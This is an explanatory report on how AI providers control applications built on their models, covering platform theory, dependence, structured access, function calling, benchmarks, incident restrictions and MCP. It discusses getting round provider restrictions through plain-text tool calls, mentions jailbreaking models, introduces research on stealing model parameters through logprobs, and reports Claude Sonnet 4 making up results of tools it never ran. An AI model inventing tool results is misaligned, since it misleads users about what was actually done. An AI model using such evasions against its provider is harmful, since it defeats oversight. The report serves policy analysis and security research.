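# How AI providers govern the applications built on their models: API features, access rules and product changes

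## AI models as platforms: interfaces, dependence and power

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own servers and sell access to them. Many people and companies, called downstream builders, use that access to make products that depend on the models, such as legal research tools, tutoring programs and writing assistants. Providers decide who may connect, which functions builders can use, what they may build and how long each of the providers' own products stays available. A builder whose product cannot work without the model has little choice but to follow these rules, even though no legislature made them.

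The rules serve purposes that can conflict. AI models can help people do harm, and providers can prevent some of it by controlling access. But providers also have commercial interests, and some sell products that compete with their own customers' products. A rule that stops criminals from using a dangerous capability may also deny competitors useful capabilities.

### How an application uses a model it does not own

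An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that one program may send to another and the replies it gets. For example, a small company might sell software for summarising contracts. When a customer uploads a contract, the software sends the AI provider the text over the internet, along with instructions (such as "list the termination clauses"), the name of the model it wants and a secret key that identifies the company's account. The provider's servers check the key and whether the account is within its rate limit, a cap on how much it may send in a given time. They then run the model on the text and return the answer. Filters may screen the text on the way in or out. The customer sees a summary under the small company's brand, and the provider bills the company for using the model.

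The company has a key and some code that sends requests, but it never holds the model itself. The provider can therefore change the product without touching that code. It can put a new version of the model behind the same name, so that the same instructions produce different answers, or it can tighten a filter, raise the price, or stop accepting the key. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, notes that developers who build on interfaces they do not maintain are exposed to such changes. Its examples are policy updates, alias changes (a model name starts to point to a different model) and deprecations (notices that an interface or model will be withdrawn on a set date).

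The provider loses most of this control when it releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without permission. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers often have no practical way to detect a breach or act on it.

### Tools that equip and restrain

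Researchers developed a vocabulary for this kind of control by studying an earlier platform, the iPhone. Ghazawneh and Henfridsson (2012), in *Balancing platform control and external contribution in third-party development*, use the term "boundary resources" for the software tools and rules through which a platform owner deals at arm's length with outside developers. Examples include APIs, software development kits (packages of tools for building applications), developer agreements and review guidelines. An owner designs these resources to equip outsiders to extend what the platform can do ("resourcing") and to increase its own control over what they add ("securing").

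When Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, outside developers could build for it only through its web browser, Safari. They made about 1,000 web applications this way. Many wanted programs that ran directly on the phone, and some broke Apple's software locks to install them, a practice known as jailbreaking. Within a year, more than 1.6 million phones had reportedly been jailbroken. Ghazawneh and Henfridsson call this self-resourcing, in which outsiders make the tools that the owner has not supplied. In 2008 Apple responded by releasing a development kit, a set of APIs and the App Store, and it set up a review team that could reject any application. By early 2009 the store had 25,000 applications and Apple had 50,000 registered developers.

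In April 2010 Apple tightened its developer agreement to require that applications be "originally written" in one of a few programming languages. This ruled out a tool Adobe was about to release that automatically converted Flash programs into iPhone applications. Ghazawneh and Henfridsson call this "sovereignty securing", or acting to keep sole control over how the platform develops. In their reading, Apple did not want to make it easy for developers to write for its competitors' phones at the same time.

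The two researchers studied a single case, chosen because it was extreme, and reconstructed it from public material such as press releases, developer agreements and some 480 online articles. The case shows that one tool can equip and restrain developers at the same time, but it cannot establish how often owners manage to balance the two.

Boundary resources differ in how strictly they control developers. A written policy against using certain data works only if developers obey it or the owner catches them, but the owner can also enforce the restriction by making the API stop returning the data. *The Governance of Facebook Platform* (Helmond, van der Vlist and colleagues, 2021) traced this through Facebook's archived developer pages and found that the technical specifications of its APIs served to enforce changes in its policy and data strategy. A later article, *API Governance* (van der Vlist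 et al., 2022), calls this a major source of Facebook's "infrastructural power". Platform power is a broader term for any ability of a platform's owner to change the terms on which dependent businesses operate.

### Outsiders push back

Ghazawneh and Henfridsson's account of the iPhone presents Apple as the main actor. Eaton, Elaluf-Calderwood and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Tuning of Boundary Resources*, thought this gave the platform's owner too much credit. They searched 4,664 technology blog articles from 2007 to 2011 for public disputes over what Apple would allow. They found 45 disputed pieces of software, involving 30 boundary resources in 15 clusters. In nine of the clusters, the resources changed over the period.

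Eaton and colleagues call this process distributed tuning. Apple, developers, phone networks, regulators and users each try to shape the same rule or piece of software. When they meet resistance, they change their aims or methods, and each adjustment leads to others. Soon after Apple banned Adobe's converter, reports appeared that the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, was starting an antitrust inquiry. Apple allowed converters again in September 2010, five months after imposing the ban. Eaton and colleagues say only that the inquiry might have contributed.

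Much weaker parties also won changes from Apple. Apple rejected an application by the political cartoonist Mark Fiore under its rule against objectionable content. Fiore won a Pulitzer Prize at about the same time, bloggers spread the story, and Apple accepted the application. Later that year it published guidelines that exempted professional satirists. Google was far more powerful than Fiore, but its telephone application, Google Voice, appeared in the store only after more than a year and an inquiry by the US communications regulator. Adobe lost its larger fight over Flash in the phone's browser. Apple never accepted a plug-in, and Adobe stopped developing one for mobile devices in November 2011.

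These cases may overstate how well protest works. A dispute entered the data only if bloggers wrote about it, so developers who gave up quietly or settled with Apple in private are missing.

Some of the same back-and-forth has appeared with generative AI. Mayer, Kostis and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Dynamics*, studied an educational content platform that introduced generative AI tools. They found that resistance and accommodation between the owner and the other participants led the owner to change how it governed them. That platform dealt in content, though, not access to models. Jailbreaking, one of the iPhone developers' best ways to resist the platform's owner, works badly against a model provider. Hackers could take apart the software on a phone they held, but a model behind an API sits on the provider's servers. Users do sometimes trick a model into breaking its rules, which is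 also called jailbreaking, but this can't bring back a model the provider has switched off.

### Depending on a store and depending on a model

Apple's disputes were mostly about reaching customers. In 2011 the *Financial Times* disliked Apple's terms for selling subscriptions, so it took its application out of the App Store and offered readers a web version. The newspaper still had its articles, and its readers could still open them on an iPhone. By contrast, if the contract-summary company's provider cuts it off, the company keeps its website and customers, but its software can no longer summarise contracts.

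Nzembayie and Urbano, in *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, distinguish between distribution dependence, where a business needs the platform to reach buyers, and capability dependence, where it needs the platform for its product to function. Under capability dependence, the provider's usage policies determine what the business can build, its prices and rate limits determine whether each sale makes money, and a new model can make the product better or worse regardless of how well it is selling. They reserve the term platform-dependent entrepreneurship for ventures that would not be viable off the platform and cannot realistically practise multihoming, which means building a product to run on more than one provider's models.

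To see how such dependence forms, they coded 100 of OpenAI's announcements from June 2020 to August 2025 and sorted the coded passages into four mechanisms:

- Infrastructure provision, 27.0 percent of the passages. A new company can rent a powerful model by use, with no need to train or host one.
- Capability scaffolding, 43.6 percent. The provider keeps adding abilities, such as image understanding, that builders can turn into products.
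- Market legitimization, 15.2 percent. The provider's reputation and safety work make investors and large customers more willing to trust products built on its models.
- Ecosystem orchestration, 14.2 percent. The provider organises the market around the model, for instance with a store for customised chatbots and with compliance tools for large companies.

The percentages describe what OpenAI talked about. They do not measure how much each mechanism helped anyone.

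Each of these forms of help also makes the builder more dependent on the provider, which Nzembayie and Urbano call the enablement–dependence paradox. The benefits come at once, but the dependence grows as a company accumulates prompts, quality tests, monitoring data and compliance documents that all fit one provider. The company would have to redo much of that work to leave, so the provider can impose a change that a newer customer would have refused. Accepting this dependence can still be rational, since a start-up without the model may have no product.

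A venture's risk depends on how much its product relies on the model. Among the 24 ventures examined in one study, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, built its main product around OpenAI's models. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, added AI features to a product that already worked without them. A harmful change by OpenAI would damage Notion's product but could stop Harvey's from working.

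The evidence that these costs actually occurred is weaker than the argument for expecting them. Nzembayie and Urbano scored how users of OpenAI's developer forum and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reacted to 32 events, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.8 in 2020 and 2021 to −0.3 in the crisis of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and at first withdrew older models. But the researchers chose the discussions for their relevance to the theory, and angry posts don't measure lost revenue. They acknowledge that they had to estimate switching costs from public sources and that their design provides only limited support for causal claims. Their logic seems sound, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

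### How captive are builders?

An AI model can be called a platform because, like older platforms, it has a shared core, an interface, and many outside products that draw on both. Van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues argue that AI's evolution into a platform is driving the industry's recent restructuring, including its acquisitions and the partnerships between AI companies and the largest technology firms. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) puts the leading models in its "captive platform" category. Customers can use the model flexibly, but the owner keeps the key resources in-house and lock-in is possible.

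Supply is also concentrated. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts four main vendors of the most advanced models, which supply thousands of developers and integrators. Many of these customers access a model through a cloud company's marketplace and must follow the marketplace's rules as well as the provider's.

A serious counterargument is that no company can exploit its customers for long if several sell models of similar quality. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of running a model towards the cost of computing its output. But it also expects AI companies to look for lasting profits in products and services built on top of models, and the risk of lock-in to move there too.

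Some builders already treat models as replaceable parts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets an institution change a setting to switch between commercial APIs, research services and models on its own machines. The system still works with no model at all. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that stands between staff and several vendors and checks who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. Nzembayie and Urbano recommend a similar device, an abstraction layer. The builder's code always calls the same internal interface, which translates each request for whichever provider is in use.

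Translation solves only part of the problem, because providers divide the same job differently. OpenAI, for example, offers content screening as a separate, free service that the builder has to call. *Beyond Training* finds that a developer who works with several vendors has to deal with a different arrangement at each. A new provider's model may also respond differently to the old prompts. Capability dependence is therefore strongest where one provider's model is clearly better at the task, or where a customer has approved only that provider. Nzembayie and Urbano accept that their theory applies less as models that builders can run themselves approach the same quality and cost as providers' models.

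### The safety case for keeping a model behind an interface

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the main safety argument for the provider's control, which has so far looked mainly like a commercial advantage. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a tool people can use and a file they can copy and alter, and publishing the file lets them do all three.

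Publishing only part of a model does little to prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users needed a substitute for that code, and those who found one online had full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that no amount of partial disclosure can limit people to beneficial uses. A developer also cannot take back a published file or stop its recipients from passing it on.

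An interface avoids these problems by giving people limited use of the model without handing over a copy. Shevlane divides the safeguards into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as leaving a dangerous skill out of training, and others are procedures. For instance, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could leave medicine in the training data but turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those safeguards or building a copy without them. For example, a cap on queries makes distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, harder.

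The strongest argument for running a model in the cloud is that the provider can change its decisions after release. Nobody can forecast every misuse in advance, but a provider that runs the model can watch how people use it, block an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Shevlane raises the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, just as the law already bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He adds that open release spreads power less than people suppose, because it gives users the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. The already powerful may also benefit most, since an employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

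The second reply shows that open release falls short of democratic control, but it does little for downstream builders, who mostly want the freedom that Shevlane describes and whose access the provider can now revoke. The argument therefore rests on the first reply, which depends on outside oversight, because without it the provider decides alone.

### Six points of control and two tests

Providers can exercise this control at six points.

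| Control point | What the provider decides | What can happen to a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Interface features | Which functions the API offers, such as function calling, by which a model can set other software running | The product cannot do what the API leaves out |
| Identity | Who may open an account or use a restricted capability | An unverified company gets a weaker service |
| Usage rules | What customers may build and do | A whole type of product is off limits |
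| Client software | Which programs may connect under a given plan | An outside tool stops working with a subscription |
| Product lifetime | When a model or interface ends | The builder has to rewrite and retest by a set date |
| Refusal to supply | Which customers it will not serve | The product loses its model |

A control works as a safety measure if it prevents a harm for a useful period without burdening legitimate users too much. The length of that period matters because few restrictions last. Hackers opened Apple's lock on the first iPhone after about a month, and they got around Apple's repair within days. The lock failed as a permanent barrier to unapproved software, but a month can be enough for other purposes, for example if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a new AI capability would help attackers find.

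The test for competition is whether a control protects a legitimate interest or shuts out rivals, and a company's stated reasons do not settle this. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, defended Apple's ban on application converters by arguing that converted applications ran poorly. That is a legitimate concern, but the ban also covered good conversions, and Apple's review team could already reject bad applications. A broad rule deserves more suspicion when a narrower one would have met the stated concern.

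OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, the model it first sold through an API in 2020, show why a control needs both tests. According to Shevlane, OpenAI wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. The rule had a clear safety rationale, since a narrow product is easier to supervise. In November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI meant to reserve the market for itself, and it may have had better safeguards by then. But builders who obeyed the rule had stayed out of what was, at that point, the technology's most valuable product category.

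## Function calling: how it works and where a provider can restrict it

A language model by itself only produces text. It can explain a shop's refund policy, but it cannot check the shop's order records or issue a refund. Function calling, also known as tool use, is an API feature that lets it do both indirectly. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run a piece of software called a function or tool, which usually belongs to the downstream builder.

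### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on a provider's model. The shop's programmers write two functions, `look_up_order`, which finds an order in the shop's database, and `issue_refund`, which refunds the customer's card. Both functions run on the shop's server, along with the harness, which is the software that sends requests to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

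A customer writes that the kettle in order A1047 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness sends this message to the provider along with definitions of the two functions. In the format of OpenAI's *function calling* guide for developers, the definitions could look like this:

```json
[
  {"type": "function",
   "name": "look_up_order",
   "description": "Find an order and return the item and price paid.",
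   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["order_id"],
     "additionalProperties": false},
   "strict": true},
  {"type": "function",
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "description": "Refund an order. Look the order up first.",
   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"},
                    "amount": {"type": "number"}},
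     "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
     "additionalProperties": false},
   "strict": true}
]
```

This is JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text. Each definition has a plain-English description, which helps the model choose between the functions, and a schema, which lists the function's inputs and their types. The setting `"strict": true` makes OpenAI's system ensure that the model's output matches the schema. The model then can't leave out the order number or add an undefined input, but it can still fill in the wrong number.

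The model does not answer the customer yet. It returns a structured call:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_71",
 "name": "look_up_order",
 "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A1047\"}"}
```

Nothing has happened in the shop's database so far. The call is only text, and the harness has to act on it. A simplified version of the shop's code would be:

```python
order = orders.find(args["order_id"])
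if call.name == "look_up_order":
    result = {"item": order.item, "paid": order.paid}
elif call.name == "issue_refund":
    if order.customer == current_customer and args["amount"] <= order.paid:
        payments.refund(order, args["amount"])
        result = {"refunded": args["amount"]}
    else:
        result = {"error": "refund not allowed"}
```

The harness sends the result back in a second request, with the same `call_id` so that the model can match the answer to the call:

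```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_71",
 "output": "{\"item\": \"kettle\", \"paid\": 34.00}"}
```

The second request normally repeats the definitions and the conversation so far, because models behind such APIs keep no memory between requests (Härtel, 2026, *Agentic Repository Mining*). The model then returns another call, for `issue_refund` with an amount of 34.00. The harness runs it and sends the result in a third request, and the model replies with a sentence telling the customer that the money is on its way. Agents, programs that let a model work through a long task, repeat this loop many times.

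The shop's code controls whether each call runs. If the model requested a £3,400 refund for the kettle, the code above would reject it. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* advises builders to check with the user before running any call with significant consequences. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in information the program already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, for instance, the refund function doesn't need an order number from the model.

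### What the provider sees

The shop runs the functions itself, but the rest of this exchange passes through the provider's servers. The provider can see the two definitions, the customer's message, both calls with their inputs, and any results the shop sends back. It can't see the code inside the functions, the rest of the database or the password for the shop's payment service. It can tell that the model generated a call to refund £34, but it relies on the shop to report whether the refund went through.

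The shop can further limit what the provider sees. `look_up_order` might fetch the customer's address and purchase history but return only the item and the price. The function definitions are harder to hide, since the model uses them to choose a function. A provider can recognise a particular program by these definitions, which became important in the dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

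Hosted tools give the provider a much larger role because they run on its servers, not the builder's. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* divides tools by where they run. "Client tools", like the shop's two functions, run in the builder's application. "Server tools", such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the builder writes no code to carry them out. If the shop's assistant used hosted web search to check whether the kettle's manufacturer had recalled it, the provider would run the search, choose what to return and charge for it. OpenAI has offered hosted web search and file search since March 2025.

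OpenAI lets builders run its shell tool, which carries out typed commands on a computer, either in a container on OpenAI's servers or on their own machines. Anthropic designs some client tools, including a shell and a text editor, and trains its Claude models to use them, but the builder has to run each call.

### Where the provider can step in

The provider could stop or change the refund at several points. At some of these, but not others, the shop could get round the restriction by telling the model to write its commands as plain text, which the harness would then pick out and run.

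| Point in the refund | What the provider can do | Would plain-text commands get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop connects with its key | Refuse the account, or limit a model to certain customers or countries | No |
| The shop chooses a model | Offer that model without function calling | Yes, usually with more errors |
| The harness sends the definitions | Limit how many tools it may define, or in what form | Yes, usually with more errors |
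| The model considers the request | Train the model to refuse certain tasks | No, because the same model writes the text |
| The model writes a call | Scan the call with a classifier and block it | No, if the classifier also scans ordinary text |
| The function runs | Switch off a hosted tool, but not one on the shop's server | No |

Access to function calling used to depend mainly on the choice of model. OpenAI launched the feature in June 2023 for versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that it had trained to produce the calls. In September 2024 it released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, without function calling. Developers who used them had to do without native tool calls or imitate them. OpenAI presented both models as early previews, so the omission looks more like unfinished engineering than a safety measure. It added function calling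 when it released the full o1 model through the API in December 2024, starting with developers in its highest usage tier, which depends mainly on how much a customer has spent.

Few current models lack the feature altogether. Google's guide, for example, lists six models and marks all of them as supporting it. The limits have moved to finer details:

- Which interface the builder uses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of the company's two main interfaces for text. The older one, Chat Completions, still supports tools with GPT-5.6.
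- How recent the model is. OpenAI's tool search, which loads definitions only when the model needs them, requires GPT-5.4 or later. Google lets builders combine hosted tools with their own functions in its standard API only on Gemini 3 models, and the same goes for returning images as results.
- How many tools a request can define. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* sets a maximum of 128. Both companies recommend far fewer: OpenAI suggests starting with under 20 and Google keeping 10 to 20 active.
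- What form the definitions take. Google supports only part of the standard it uses for schemas, and when a builder forces the model to make a call, the API may reject very large or deeply nested ones.

The shop would hardly notice most of these, but the first could affect a builder who wants to multihome. Google Cloud accepts function-calling requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so the same code can work with both companies' models. That code can't use tools with GPT-6 Astra until the builder adapts it to the Responses API. There may be a good technical reason for the change, since OpenAI's reasoning models return records of their reasoning alongside tool calls, and the builder has to send these back with the results. Even so, the change makes supporting two providers more work.

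Country limits apply to the whole API, including function calling. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports API access, so a business elsewhere has no supported access to the model or its tools. Providers also reserve some capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, an arrangement known as trusted access.

Classifiers and trained refusals respond to what the customer is doing. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmless requests and attempts to write malware. OpenAI runs safety checks of this kind, including some for cybersecurity. But a provider often has too little context to judge a tool call. A call for a £34 refund looks the same whether it comes from an honest shop or from a thief who has stolen the shop's API key. The model has a similar problem, because its information about the outside world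 comes only from the builder. A builder could label a live payment system as a test, and the model might have no way to detect this.

### Imitating a missing feature

Commands in plain text can replace function calling because function calling itself works largely through text. OpenAI says it inserts the function definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, "in a syntax the model has been trained on". The builder pays for this text like any other. Anthropic also adds a system prompt to enable tool use, which is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting (a token is a word or part of a word).

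Härtel imitated function calling to let models explore software projects. The prompt told the model to put each command between an opening and a closing tag. When the closing tag appeared, generation stopped, and the harness extracted the command, ran it and added the output to the conversation. This method needs no tool support from the API, and the researcher can read the whole exchange as ordinary text.

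Without native function calling, a builder loses the benefit of the model's training on the native format and the provider's enforcement of that format. In Härtel's trial runs in January 2026, only one of the models he tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used the tags reliably. He therefore ran Mistral Large 3 with native calls only, and he left Llama 3.3 70B out of the tool-using experiments because its tool calls were unreliable. A builder can partly make up for the loss if the API still offers structured outputs, a separate feature that makes a model's answer fit a schema. The model can then fill in a form that serves as a tool call.

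Small drops in the success rate of each call matter because they compound over long tasks. Suppose, as an illustration, that each call succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the calls are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* calls is then *p*ⁿ. A 20-call task would succeed 82% of the time if each call had a 99% chance of success, but only 36% of the time if each had a 95% chance. The shop's refund needs only two calls, so it would succeed 98% or 90% of the time. Removing native function calling would therefore be a nuisance for the shop, but it could ruin a product that carries out long tasks on its own.

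Real harnesses do better than this because they can retry failed calls. If the harness caught every failed call and repeated it once, the failure rate per call would drop from 5% to 0.25%, and the 20-call task would finish about 95% of the time. Retrying works well for malformed commands because code can detect them, but it doesn't help when the model writes a correctly formatted refund for the wrong order.

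### How much reliability is at stake

The best-known test of function calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao et al., 2025). It gives a model a question and a set of functions, then compares the structure of the resulting call with a reference answer. Some tasks require several calls at once, and in others the model should not call any function. Testers can run it in a native mode or in a prompt mode, where the function definitions go into the prompt and the test software extracts calls from the model's text.

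Models do not always score higher with native function calling than with prompting. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran BFCL in both native and prompt mode on models that supported them. Two small Llama models scored higher in prompt mode on all task types. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano did better in prompt mode on simple tasks but much better in native mode on tasks that took several exchanges. The scoring may explain part of the result on simple tasks, because GPT-5 nano could solve some of the arithmetic without calling a function, which BFCL counts as an error.

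The number of tools seems to make a large difference. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 250 realistic tasks, such as looking up flights or editing files, and scored whether they reached the right outcome. They compared native calls with calls written as a list in the model's ordinary text. The models had either only the tools each task needed or more than 220 to choose from. Six models completed all four combinations. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

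| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, prompted | 220+ tools, native | 220+ tools, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, original version | 42.1 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

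Prompting lowered most models' scores only slightly or not at all when they had few tools, but it lowered the scores of five of the six when they had many. Claude Sonnet 4 did far worse in both conditions, often because it made up the results of tools it had never run. Lei and colleagues blame a mismatch between their prompt and the format Anthropic had used in training. They tried only one prompt design, so scores might have fallen less with a better one.

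The same experiment shows how a limit on the number of tools can hurt a product even when the provider bans nothing. OpenAI's API accepted at most 128 tools for GPT-5, so Lei and colleagues had to use prompting instead of function calling for the larger set. GPT-5 scored 68.1 with few tools, the best of any model, but 23.4 with the larger set. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of choosing among so many tools. The score was 45.0 when a search step first picked out the five most relevant groups of tools. A builder facing such a limit would do better to select tools than to imitate function calling through prompting.

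These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones depend less on the native format. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared native JSON calls with short Python programs that called the same functions, using 309 BFCL tasks and 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released up to July 2026. Code did as well as native calls or better in 11 of the 14 models, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost about 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python could not run. Code could also handle more calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop native calls when a task needed more than about 70, but its programs made all 100 calls in the largest test.

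Patel and colleagues also tried sequences of 2 to 20 calls in which each call depended on the last. For sequences of 12 or more, models did 18.8 percentage points better with code. Across all 52 tasks, however, seven models did worse with code, six did better and one did equally well. The functions were dummies that only recorded their inputs, so the model had to work out each intermediate answer itself. In the shop example, the program would have to wait for the database to supply the price. The models in the paper's own example also sent their programs through a tool for running commands, so the experiment did not test what happens when a provider removes tool calls entirely.

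Plain-text calls may also be more sensitive to how a builder words the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how much wording changes alone shift a comparison between two models. On questions about molecules, tools made the comparison less stable than a fixed way of reading off the answer in 10 of 12 cases with plain-text calls, and in none with native calls. On graph problems, this happened in 4 of 9 cases with plain-text calls and in 1 with native calls. This means more testing for builders, because a seemingly harmless edit to the instructions could change whether the model uses a tool.

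The results suggest that withholding function calling would be a weak safety measure. It would stop few people who can write a harness, and writing one is getting easier as models improve at coding. The most harm would fall on products with many tools or long tasks. Withholding it could still matter for competition, since a provider that kept native calling for its own products would give them an advantage in reliability.

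### When a hosted tool goes away

The shop can't restore a hosted tool by having the model imitate a call to it. If the provider has switched off web search, the shop can still tell the model to write "search for kettle recalls", but no program on the provider's side will run the search. The shop would have to buy search from another company and connect it as its own function.

How much this affects a builder depends on the tool. A competent programmer can set up a place to run code, and several companies sell web search. A hosted agent, which combines a model, a harness and a set of tools on the provider's servers, is harder to replace. Google offers one called Antigravity and set 5 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2026 preview version. The newer version kept the web search and command-running tools but changed others. A builder whose software relied on the old set had to adapt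 by that date, whereas the shop can keep `look_up_order` unchanged for as long as it likes.

### Restricting tools after an incident

A provider may want to cut back tools quickly, for example if it finds criminals using its model to run automated attacks. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out how developers could prepare for this. O'Brien et al. agree with Shevlane that nobody can foresee every misuse before release, and add that users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, including by connecting it to tools.

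Their proposal groups the possible responses into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Several apply directly to function calling. A developer could cap the number of function calls a model makes in a given time, limit the model to answering questions instead of carrying out tasks, or limit its access to outside tools and the web. Any of these can come with an allowlist of approved customers who keep the full service.

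O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It notifies customers and the authorities, identifies the attackers and adds further controls, then lifts the limit several months later.

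The company in this story limits prompts, which is a better choice than removing function calling. Without function calling, an attacker can still write tool calls as plain text, but under a prompt limit each step uses a prompt. The limit slows legitimate agents just as much, and attackers can spread their work over many accounts unless the provider can link those accounts.

Much of the plan is about preparation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a provider decide in advance what will trigger a restriction, reserve the right to act in its contracts, and define fallbacks for customers. The shop's fallback might be to pass refund requests to its staff. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discusses the same proposal and stresses that it depends on continuous logging and preset thresholds. This preparation also helps builders, who can plan for restrictions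 they know about.

The main doubt is whether a company would use these powers when doing so is expensive. A restriction can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the pressure against acting to grow as more businesses depend on a model. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to counter it. They also accept that the plan mostly can't be enforced for open-weight models. Their cases are hypothetical, so they show how the parts of the plan would fit together but not how well any restriction would work.

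### What the Model Context Protocol changes

Builders can partly protect themselves by making their tools easy to move between providers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps with this. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Before that, platforms relied on their own connectors, according to Lei and colleagues.

Under MCP, a courier company could run a server that lists its tools, accepts calls to them and returns results in a common format. Any application with an MCP client, the software that connects to such servers, can then use those tools. If every pairing of ten applications and thirty services needed its own connector, developers would have to build 300. With a shared standard, they would need only ten clients and thirty servers. The protocol also covers data sources and ready-made prompts.

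MCP standardises how an application connects to tools, but the provider still decides how the application connects to the model. If the shop connected its assistant to the courier through MCP, its harness would fetch the courier's tool definitions, convert them to the provider's function-calling format and send them with the customer's message. The model would return an ordinary function call, which the harness would pass to the courier. The provider could still cap the number of definitions, scan the calls or offer a model that can't make them.

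Builders can even reach those limits sooner when tools are easy to connect. Lei and colleagues gathered 65 MCP servers with 552 tools, whose definitions alone came to more than 147,000 tokens. Most of the models they tested could not process that many at once.

Providers also choose how much of the standard to support. Google calls the MCP support in its software kits experimental. It covers tools but not data sources or prompts, though builders can connect those themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI can both connect to remote MCP servers for the builder, and OpenAI maintains its own connectors to popular services. Builders who use these options don't have to run a client, but they depend on the provider to make the connection, and the provider can stop doing so.

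A shop that runs its own MCP client avoids that risk. It can switch to another provider's model and keep the same link to the courier. It would still have to test whether the new model picks the right tool and fills in the right order number.

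## Interface features withheld: token probabilities, reasoning traces and fine-tuning

Besides returning a model's answers and tool calls, an API can report the probability the model assigned to each word, show the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and let customers train the model further on their own examples. OpenAI has restricted all three features. The restrictions protect trade secrets and may prevent some misuse, but they make it harder for builders and outside researchers to check what a model is doing.

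### What token probabilities are for

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)
```

Suppose the shop from the previous section asks the model to label each message as a refund request or a complaint. The software can act on the label "refund" if the model gives it a probability of 0.98, but pass the message to staff if the probability is 0.55. Without the probabilities, the software would receive the same label in both cases.

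APIs that offer token probabilities usually return them as logarithms (logprobs), and only for the few most likely tokens. Some APIs have also accepted a logit bias, a number the customer adds to a token's score to make that token more or less likely. Customers use it to block unwanted words or keep answers within a fixed set of labels.

Two groups of researchers independently found that these two features, though they look harmless, together exposed part of the hidden model. They published their results in March 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

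### Why the scores reveal part of the model

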